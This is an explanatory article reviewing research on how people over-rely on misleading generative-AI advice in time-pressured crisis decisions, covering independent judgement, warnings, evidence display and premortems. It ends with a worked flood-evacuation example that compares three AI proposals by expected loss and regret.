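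In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested the procedure on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each classroom scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The good advice was that silence is weak evidence of low engagement, while the misleading advice presented it as proof and emphasised calling on students at random.

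Yan randomly assigned 80 people to each of three groups. The first group gave an initial answer, read the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The second read the recommendation before answering, and the third had no AI. Both groups with AI received 12 recommendations, six of them misleading. The table gives the results for the people who passed checks on attention and speed.

| Outcome | Own answer first | AI first |
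|---|---|---|
| Correct despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both the misleading plan and its reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, people who answered before seeing it did about as well as those without AI, while people who saw the advice first did worse. The main result also held when Yan included everyone in the two AI groups.

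The difference with good advice was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. On these averages, answering first gains 16 points when the advice is misleading and loses one when it is good, so it is worthwhile if more than about 6 percent of the advice is misleading. A rough calculation from the published range of uncertainty allows a loss of up to 12 points on good advice, in which case at least 43 percent of the advice would have to be misleading for answering first to be worthwhile.

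Yan cautions that the groups differed in more than timing. People who answered first also had to work out an answer for themselves, and may have felt committed to it. Of the two groups with AI, only the one that saw the advice first was prompted to reread the scenario before the final answer, which should have helped that group, if anything. The trial therefore supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show that delay alone would help. It also had no deadline, so it provides little evidence of how much time the procedure would add in an emergency.

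### What the delay costs under a deadline

In 2021, before chatbots were writing crisis plans, Zana Buçinca and colleagues proposed "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. They found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Two of the same researchers later helped test whether the benefit holds under time pressure (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). Participants used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes.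 Some had a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien.

| | Seconds per alien | Flawed advice copied | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, advice first | 76 | 41% | 0.77 |
| No clock, own answer first | 79 | 36% | 0.79 |
| Clock, advice first | 41 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Clock, own answer first | 55 | 44% | 0.76 |

The order made a significant difference only under time pressure, when people who saw the advice first were faster but copied significantly more of the flawed recommendations. Accuracy was similar in both orders, partly because half of the flawed recommendations were for the second-best medicine, which still earned half a mark.

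Answering first therefore added 14 seconds per alien, or about a third more time. Over 20 minutes, that means treating 22 aliens instead of 29. A dispatcher who makes dozens of small decisions an hour might reasonably refuse to accept that delay. A crisis team usually has one main choice to make, and it gains little by finishing early unless the harm is growing while it thinks.

The delay may also suit some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants by how often they copied flawed advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who copied most scored 55 percent with early advice and 70 percent when they answered first. The others were about equally accurate either way, and faster with early advice. This analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to copy stayed fairly stable through the session. An organisation could look for the same tendency in exercises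 and put someone who seldom copies on every call.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, those who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after it ended, even where this made them less accurate. A team that rehearses only 20-minute emergencies could likewise rush through one that allows six hours.

Advice that arrives late can also go unused. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which people usually relied less on AI advice when they had less time to reconsider their first answer. The duty officer therefore has to set aside a few minutes to consider the proposals, or she may dismiss a good one because she has already started on her own plan.

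Giving a first answer also doesn't reliably protect people who do reconsider. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone before seeing the AI's answer. On the questions the AI got wrong, they began with 203 correct answers and abandoned 94 of them (46 percent) after seeing its advice.

### Confidence figures, warnings and evidence

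Chen and colleagues also compared six additions to the advice, with 18 people trying each. Showing how confident the AI was improved accuracy. Two designs meant to encourage reflection, having people enter their own confidence and having the AI ask questions about its suggestion, did not significantly improve it. The paper is inconsistent about whether written or visual explanations helped. With such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't show that reflection is useless.

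A confidence figure takes a second to read, whereas the AI's questions had the highest information load of the six by the researchers' measure. But the figure helps only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. A developer can check that for meal planning, where there are many answers to mark as right or wrong, but not for evacuation plans, where a high figure could make the pull stronger.

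A warning about AI errors takes little time to read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, with advice from an AI. The advice was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same kind. One group first read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third read neither statement.

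When the AI was wrong, people who had read about its errors misclassified 13 percent of the samples, compared with 20 percent for people who had read about its correct answers and 29 percent for people who had read neither. Only the gap between 13 and 29 percent was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the samples with AI advice. The experiment is therefore fair evidence for giving people a warning, but weak evidence that telling them the AI is "20 percent wrong" works better than telling them it is "80 percent correct". The warning did not appear to make people reject good advice.

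In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also helped. People who read it repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes when they later worked without the AI. In a third, people who had AI advice made more errors than people who worked unaided, even though the warning gave some protection. People can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the students who had read no warning later estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, yet they had followed its bad advice most often.

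A crisis team can't say what percentage of its chatbot's strategies fail, because nobody has measured it. It could instead warn of a likely error, such as "This plan may use roads that have closed since the last report." The duty officer would then at least know whom to call, although these experiments did not test such a specific warning.

The software can also put the evidence next to the advice. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They had five minutes per claim and could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also wrote an explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed poor.

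Everyone in that experiment had access to the documents, so it can't show how much bad advice the documents kept people from accepting. It does suggest that people will check evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues contrast this with a study that put the sources behind external links, where people opened at least one link only 22 to 28 percent of the time. A crisis team could have the AI quote the relevant line of the situation report beside each claim in a proposal. If no line supports the claim that the south road is open, the team can see that at once. Somebody still has to check each quotation against the report, because a language model can invent quotations.

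### What a premortem improves

A premortem comes later, after the team has chosen a plan. Collins describes Klein's procedure in *The premortem*. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have recorded every reason, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

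*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) describes the trial closest to crisis management. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The trial did not measure decision quality. Lower confidence helps a team that has a bad plan, but it could make a team hesitate over a good one.

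Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring quality in 2016. As Collins describes their experiment, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Compared with the brainstorming teams, the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and suggested more effective changes to the plan.

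A shorter version may be enough when time is short. Teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military method for evaluating plans, without taking longer to plan. None of these trials involved AI proposals. A premortem also starts from the proposed plan, so it may expose a weakness in the AI's evacuation route without prompting anyone to consider keeping residents indoors.

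Across four studies with 2,345 people, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck. People were no more likely to take action to improve their results. Participants worked alone on tasks such as predicting basketball results or setting health goals. A crisis team has better reason to think about the weather, but it should also ask what it could do wrong itself, such as calling the bus company too late.

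Teams can also identify a problem without changing their plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams starting a year-long project to make a computer game. Each team listed about 18 reasons the project might fail and about 17 remedies. Many of the reasons were about overcomplicated designs, yet surprisingly few teams simplified theirs. A crisis leader should therefore end a premortem by changing the plan, sending someone to check a particular fact, or explaining why neither is necessary.

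### What the advice itself costs in attention

All of these safeguards assume that the team has attention to spare for the AI. An experiment by CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, suggests that a busy operator may not. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten CAE employees with no military experience to protect a simulated site from intruders, attacks and accidents by directing a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

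The assistant used three language models. One drew up a full plan at the start, another turned the plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds whenever events changed, and the third answered typed questions. Each participant completed four sessions, one with the assistant and one without it at each of two levels of demand. The low-demand sessions had five threats, one after another, and the high-demand sessions had 14, some at the same time.

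| Threats handled | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet sessions, investigated | 100% | 96% |
| Quiet sessions, resolved | 80% | 76% |
| Busy sessions, investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Busy sessions, resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |

The assistant did not measurably increase the number of threats resolved or shorten response times. In the busy sessions, people with the assistant investigated about nine of the 14 threats, compared with nearly 12 without it. This difference was statistically significant, although the paper's conclusion describes performance as comparable.

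Distraction was the likely cause, based on eye-tracking data. In the busy sessions, participants spent an average of 92 seconds looking at the assistant and 74 seconds less looking at the simulation. They looked at the assistant for about as long in the quiet sessions, when they had more attention to spare. They typed few questions, which suggests that most of the distraction came from reading and monitoring the assistant's text. Price and colleagues blame the dense text, an unrefined interface and the assistant's limited connection to the simulation. For example, it had no data on where the units were.

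Most of the AI's suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but it invented a location for the main entrance and confirmed that extra armed units were available when there were none. To catch such errors, participants would have had to look away from the site for even longer.

The study had only ten participants, but each worked both with and without the assistant, so it could still detect a large and consistent effect. A rough 95 percent range for the fall in investigated threats, calculated from the published figures, is 8 to 25 percentage points. The fall was therefore probably real for this assistant and this kind of user, but its size is uncertain.

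The lack of a gain in resolved threats is harder to interpret. A rough calculation suggests that in the busy sessions, the assistant could have raised or lowered the share resolved by about 14 percentage points, or two threats in 14, without the study detecting it. The participants were also learning the simulation and the assistant at once, and the right response was usually to send a suitable unit. An experienced commander with a harder problem and a better interface might benefit from the assistant. The study shows that credible advice can make people miss things, but not how often this would happen in a real operations centre.

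A team can limit the distraction by having one person read the AI's output and report to the others at agreed times, so the rest can keep watching the fire. A duty officer working alone could ask for proposals once, read them and close the window. She would miss some updates but avoid rereading the plan every time the wording changed. Both suggestions are inferences from the eye-tracking results, since Price and colleagues tested neither.

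### What fits 90 seconds, 20 minutes and several hours

None of the trials here tested a crisis team at these three deadlines, so the last three columns of the table are inferred. The times are measured unless marked otherwise.

| Safeguard | Time it takes | 90 seconds | 20 minutes | Several hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | 14 extra seconds per puzzle under time pressure; about two minutes for a team (inferred) | No | Yes | Yes, and again for each new major choice |
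| Warning about errors | A few seconds (inferred) | In training only | Yes, naming a likely error | Yes, updated as errors come to light |
| Evidence beside the advice | Up to five minutes per claim | One glance, such as at a camera | Yes, for the claims that matter most | Yes, for any claim that could change the choice |
| Premortem | 45 minutes in the engineers' trial; about three minutes for a short form (inferred) | No | Short form, for the chosen plan only | Full form |
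| One person reads the AI's output | A few minutes of that person's time (inferred) | No, because nobody has time to read it | Yes, if she has a colleague | Yes, with reports at agreed times |

The tunnel operator gets almost no protection from this list, so he depends on instructions and exercises prepared beforehand.

The duty officer could spend two minutes on independent judgements while a colleague runs the chatbot, three minutes reading the proposals, five checking facts by telephone and three on a premortem. That leaves seven minutes to choose a plan and give the order. Nobody has tested this combination, and each step leaves less time for the others. If the fire speeds up, she should drop the premortem first, because none of its trials involved AI advice. She should keep the independent judgements, which have the best evidence of protecting against misleading advice and add little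 delay while the chatbot is still writing.

The water company has six hours, enough to use every safeguard in full, but by the fourth hour its staff may have read so many AI updates that none of them can judge the situation independently. It could keep one experienced manager away from the AI's output until the main decision, give her the laboratory results and the tanker count, and ask what she would do.

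## A worked flood decision with three AI proposals

The town and all the figures in this example are invented. An old levee protects 4,000 people, a hospital and a care home from a rising river. At 2 p.m. a patrol finds water seeping through the levee. The river should peak in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Moving the patients and care-home residents takes three hours because the ambulances have to make several trips, while everyone else can leave in 90 minutes. The mayor therefore has 20 minutes to decide. She is on a call with the fire chief, the hospital manager, a levee engineer and the duty officer who runs the AI system.

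### The first ten minutes

The duty officer spends the first minute looking for a protocol. Under US Army Corps of Engineers guidance in the WBDG library, a levee's emergency plan should include trigger elevations, evacuation routes and flood fighting. The town's plan requires a full evacuation when the river gauge reads 4.6 metres. It now reads 4.0, and the forecast peak is 4.5. The plan doesn't mention seepage, so the team can't use it to choose between the proposals, but they can still use its routes and trigger. The mayor sends the ambulance crews to the hospital straight away, since she will probably need them and can easily send them back.

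For the next two minutes, each person writes down an option. The mayor would evacuate everyone, the fire chief and the engineer would reinforce the levee, and the hospital manager would move the patients upstairs. Meanwhile, the duty officer gives the AI system the situation report and the levee plan, and keeps its answer off the shared screen.

The team then spends three minutes reading the AI's proposals. The losses in the table are in harm units, a single scale that combines deaths, injuries, damage and disruption. The council scored full, partial and no evacuation on this scale in an exercise the previous winter.

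| Option | What it involves | Loss if the levee holds | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Evacuate everyone now by the hill road | 30 | 40 |
| B | Move the hospital and care home now by the river road, and the rest if a trigger is met | 12 | 60 |
| C | Keep everyone in place and reinforce the levee | 5 | 200 |

Real authorities issue staged orders like B. After a levee broke near Seattle in December 2025, the City of Tukwila's *Desimone Levee Breach Information* (2025) told people in one zone to go now and those across the river to be ready.

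From the sixth minute to the eighth, the team applies two hard constraints set in advance. Every patient must have electricity throughout, and nobody may work on the levee without a clear way off it. The hospital's generator is in the basement, so the team rejects moving patients upstairs. The AI's version of C has no escape route for the crews, so the fire chief adds one, along with a lookout.

The team then looks for shared assumptions. A and B both use the school as a shelter, but the flood map shows that it is on low ground, so the team switches to a sports hall on the hill. During Hawaii's floods in March 2026, about 185 people and 50 pets had to leave a school shelter when it flooded, according to WTOP News' *230 people are rescued as flash flooding hits Hawaii* (2026). The team also notes that B depends on the river road. KIOS's *Hawaii's worst flooding in 20 years prompts evacuations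 as more rain looms* (2026) quotes an alert from the same emergency that the last road out of one area was at high risk of failure.

### Comparing A, B and C

The engineer puts the chance that the levee fails at 20 percent. The expected losses are then

A: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32

B: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 60 = 21.6

C: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 200 = 44

The fire chief thinks the chance is nearer 40 percent, and the hospital manager says 10. To see whether this matters, the duty officer works out where the best option changes. If *p* is the chance of failure, the expected losses are 30 + 10*p* for A, 12 + 48*p* for B and 5 + 195*p* for C. B and C tie when

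12 + 48*p* = 5 + 195*p*, which gives *p* = 7/147, or about 5 percent.

A and B tie when

30 + 10*p* = 12 + 48*p*, which gives *p* = 18/38, or about 47 percent.

| Chance of failure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.2 | 13.0 | **8.9** |
| 10% | 31.0 | **16.8** | 24.5 |
| 20% | 32.0 | **21.6** | 44.0 |
| 40% | 34.0 | **31.2** | 83.0 |
| 50% | **35.0** | 36.0 | 102.5 |

All three estimates fall between 5 and 47 percent, the range in which B has the lowest expected loss, so the team doesn't need to settle which estimate is right.

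B is also the best choice under minimax regret. If the levee holds, C is the best option, with A 25 units worse and B 7 units worse. If it fails, A is the best option, with B 20 units worse and C 160 units worse. The largest regrets are therefore 25 for A, 20 for B and 160 for C. A and B are close on this measure, but C is a very poor choice under both methods once failure is a serious possibility.

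### When to stop checking

By the thirteenth minute, proposal B ranks first, and everyone can think of something else to check. Another check is worth making only if its result could change the ranking. The harm avoided by changing the ranking, multiplied by the chance of getting such a result, must also exceed the harm caused by the delay.

Asking a second engineer whether the chance of failure is 10 or 40 percent fails the first part, since the mayor would order B either way. Calling about the river road passes it. The engineer sees a 10 percent chance that the road is already flooded. If so, the ambulances would have to turn back, and B's expected loss would rise to 80. If the team knew this beforehand, it could order A instead, at 32. Finding out is therefore worth

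0.1 × (80 − 32) = 4.8 units.

The team estimates that each minute of delay loses 0.5 units. A three-minute call to the highways office is worth the 1.5 units lost, but a ten-minute survey by a police car isn't worth the 5 units lost.

The case for the call is much firmer than the case against the survey. The call would still be worth making if the chance of flooding were only 4 percent. But the survey would become worth doing if that chance were 11 percent, because knowing would then be worth 5.3 units. It would also be worth doing if the ambulances could use the hill road under B with an expected loss below 30. A team should treat a result as close as 4.8 against 5 as a tie.

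These values assume that the check always gives the right answer. In an MIT lecture, de Neufville explains that the value of perfect information is an upper limit, so a decision maker can rule out any test that costs more. The same rule applies to inspecting the levee. If the team knew for certain whether it would hold, it would choose C or A accordingly, for an expected loss of

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12.

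That is 9.6 units better than B, which equals the loss from about 19 minutes of delay. An inspection that takes longer would lose more than it gains, and a real one has to be much quicker because it may be wrong. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) similarly uses information values to measure how much uncertainties such as dike height matter to a decision about a flood detention basin.

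The duty officer calls the highways office, which says the road is dry. Meanwhile, the others run a short premortem and point out that the road could flood later with ambulances already on it, so the fire chief posts someone at its lowest point to redirect them. If nobody had answered the call, B's expected loss would have been 27.4, including the risk to the road, which is still lower than A's at the engineer's 20 percent chance of failure.

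The rule also applies to the meeting itself. Delay loses 0.5 units a minute, so a 20-minute discussion loses 10 units, while B beats A by only 10.4. The discussion is barely worth having if the mayor would otherwise have ordered A at the start, but it is worth much more if she would have chosen C. Either way, she should give the order as soon as no remaining check is worth the delay, which here is after 16 minutes.

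### The order, the trigger and the record

The mayor orders B and tells the other residents to get ready. She then tells the duty officer to order everyone out, without needing to ask her first, if the gauge reaches 4.6 metres or the patrol sees muddy water coming through the levee. Muddy water would suggest that the flow is carrying soil away.

The top of the levee is at 5.0 metres. If the river rises by 20 centimetres an hour, the gauge trigger gives residents two hours to leave, half an hour more than they need. The trigger gives less protection if the levee fails from within. Johnson (2025), in *Damage from record flooding in Washington state is profound*, reports that the fire service in Pacific, near Seattle, first learned of a levee breach when a caller reported water in an apartment. Crews had to pull some people from their windows. B's loss of 60 if the levee fails is meant to include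 this risk, which is also a reason to keep the patrol in place all night.

In the last minutes, the duty officer records the options, the loss figures, the three estimates of failure, the result of the call and the trigger. He also records that the mayor would have chosen A if she had put the chance of failure above about 47 percent.

This record will matter if the levee holds, which the engineer thinks has a four in five chance of happening, because people will then ask why frail patients had to move. In Washington state, thousands of people had to leave their homes before the Skagit River crested, and the river stayed below the level that officials feared could topple a floodwall. Goldstein-Street and Cornfield (2025), in *Long path to recovery ahead for areas hit by Washington’s record floods*, report that some evacuees returned within hours. An evacuation that turns out to be unnecessary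 may still have been the right decision. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates that if officials accept at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, they must expect at least 76 percent of their evacuations to be false alarms.

### The same decision in 90 seconds or six hours

Suppose instead that the patrol reports part of the levee sliding, and the duty officer has 90 seconds. He has no time to read proposals or consult the team, so he follows the protocol for evacuating everyone. The engineer and the mayor should have agreed beforehand to use it when the levee visibly moves, because movement puts the chance of failure above 47 percent. He checks the patrol's camera, sounds the sirens and sends people near the breach upstairs if they can't get away in time.

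A longer deadline can also shrink suddenly. CBS News reports that in 2017, managers at Oroville Dam in California repeatedly told the public that there was no imminent threat, but later endorsed an evacuation order because the emergency spillway could fail within an hour.

If the team has six hours to decide, delay does much less harm at first. If each minute of delay does 0.05 units of harm, an hour's inspection of the levee adds 3 units and could be worthwhile even if it provides only a third of the value of perfect information. The team can also check the river road and ask the AI for options that don't depend on it.

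Whether to wait depends partly on how much the team expects to learn. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr imagine two officials who each face a 30 percent chance of hurricane-force winds in 36 hours. It could make sense for the official in Miami to evacuate immediately, because the forecast there is expected to improve little over the next 12 hours, and for the official in Norfolk to wait, because a sharp improvement is expected. The town's team should likewise ask when the next river forecast is due and whether it could change the order.

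The team can also use the time to make evacuation faster. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) found that for hurricane decisions that need 48 to 72 hours' lead time, shortening that lead time by six hours could cut the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent in some regions. If the town borrows enough ambulances to move its patients in two hours, it gains an hour to learn about the levee.

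*Dynamic decision making for dam-break emergency management* (Peng and Zhang, 2013) recommends deciding again when the information changes significantly, such as after a new storm forecast or a major repair. It advises against constantly recalculating in between, because little may have changed.

Finding the best moment to act is harder than the example suggests. The harm from each extra minute of delay rises steeply as the last safe departure approaches, so assuming a constant rate can mislead. Regnier and Harr consider full optimisation in real time unrealistic in most situations, partly because this harm is so hard to estimate. The team could instead set two times to reconsider the decision and a deadline for the patients to leave.

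### Which steps rest on evidence

| Step | Minutes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a protocol | 0–1 | Checklist trials in simulated surgery; judgement for floods |
| Write own option, then read the AI's | 1–6 | Trials with people working alone |
| Apply hard constraints | 6–8 | Logic, with limits set by judgement |
| Look for shared assumptions | 8–10 | Studies of models' shared errors; no trial of the method |
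| Compare losses | 10–13 | Arithmetic, with inputs set by judgement |
| Test the leading option | 13–16 | Premortem trials without AI; arithmetic for when to stop |
| Order, set the trigger and record | 16–20 | Lessons from accidents, and judgement |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the minutes for each step are a guess. The evidence for staged evacuation is also limited. *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters*, a review of research on people at risk, found little clear guidance on how to build an evacuation around the most vulnerable or match them to suitable shelters.

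### How the loss figures can mislead

Changing one invented figure can undo the team's agreement. If B's loss when the levee fails is 100 instead of 60, A becomes the better choice once the chance of failure exceeds about 23 percent, instead of 47. B would still be better at the engineer's estimate of 20 percent, but A would be better at the fire chief's 40 percent, so the two would then have to settle on an estimate.

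The harm of moving patients is just as uncertain. CBS News' *These 100 U.S. nursing homes face perilous flood risk* describes a study of three Gulf hurricanes. In the month after each one, nursing homes in the affected regions had more deaths than expected, 277 more in total, which the researchers linked to evacuation. *Importance of individualized disaster preparedness for hospitalized or institutionalized patients* reports that 39 of 338 patients at one hospital died during an emergency evacuation after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Staff shortages and failed communications may have made things worse. But waiting is dangerous too. In September 2026, staff at a Minnesota nursing home had to push residents' wheelchairs through floodwater, and the last three residents left on hospital beds raised as high as they would go.

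If moving the patients does 10 units more harm than the council assumed, the losses from A and B both rise by 10. C is then the best option as long as the chance of failure is below 12 percent, rather than 5 percent, so staying would be best if the hospital manager's estimate of 10 percent is right.

What is counted can matter even more. *Risk-based decision-making for evacuation in case of imminent threat of flooding* (Kolen and van Gelder, 2018) describes a Dutch case in which evacuating causes 25 deaths and costs 6 billion euros. If evacuation would save 1,000 lives in a flood and only lives count, it is worthwhile when the chance of flooding is above 2.5 percent. If each life is valued at 6.7 million euros and people also save goods worth 12 billion euros, the threshold is 33 percent. With the same value per life but goods worth only 12 million euros, the threshold is 92 percent.

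A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. Under B, most of the harm falls on the patients if the levee holds, but more of it falls on the other residents if the levee fails. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes research that found the consequences of a wrong evacuation decision differ greatly between groups. The mayor should therefore see the expected deaths and injuries in each group beside the total, and decide openly whether she accepts them.

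Averages are also harder to defend when a town makes such a choice only once. Boncompte Pons warns that probability calculations can mislead in unrepeatable decisions. In this case, regret leads to the same choice without using probabilities, but it relies on the same loss figures. A chatbot will supply those figures if asked, and they will look as precise as the council's. The team should not use a chatbot's figures to rank that chatbot's own proposals.

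Leaving out the figures has risks too. In Waterproef, the largest evacuation exercise ever held in the Netherlands, the authorities put the chance of flooding at 40 to 45 percent. Evacuation could have saved about 8,000 lives, but nobody gave the decision makers figures for its cost, and they postponed the full evacuation until the next day. Kolen and van Gelder calculate that evacuation was worthwhile if the chance of flooding exceeded 9 to 12 percent. That threshold depends on their own loss figures, but the authorities' estimate was more than three times as high. They suggest the missing cost figures may have contributed to the delay.
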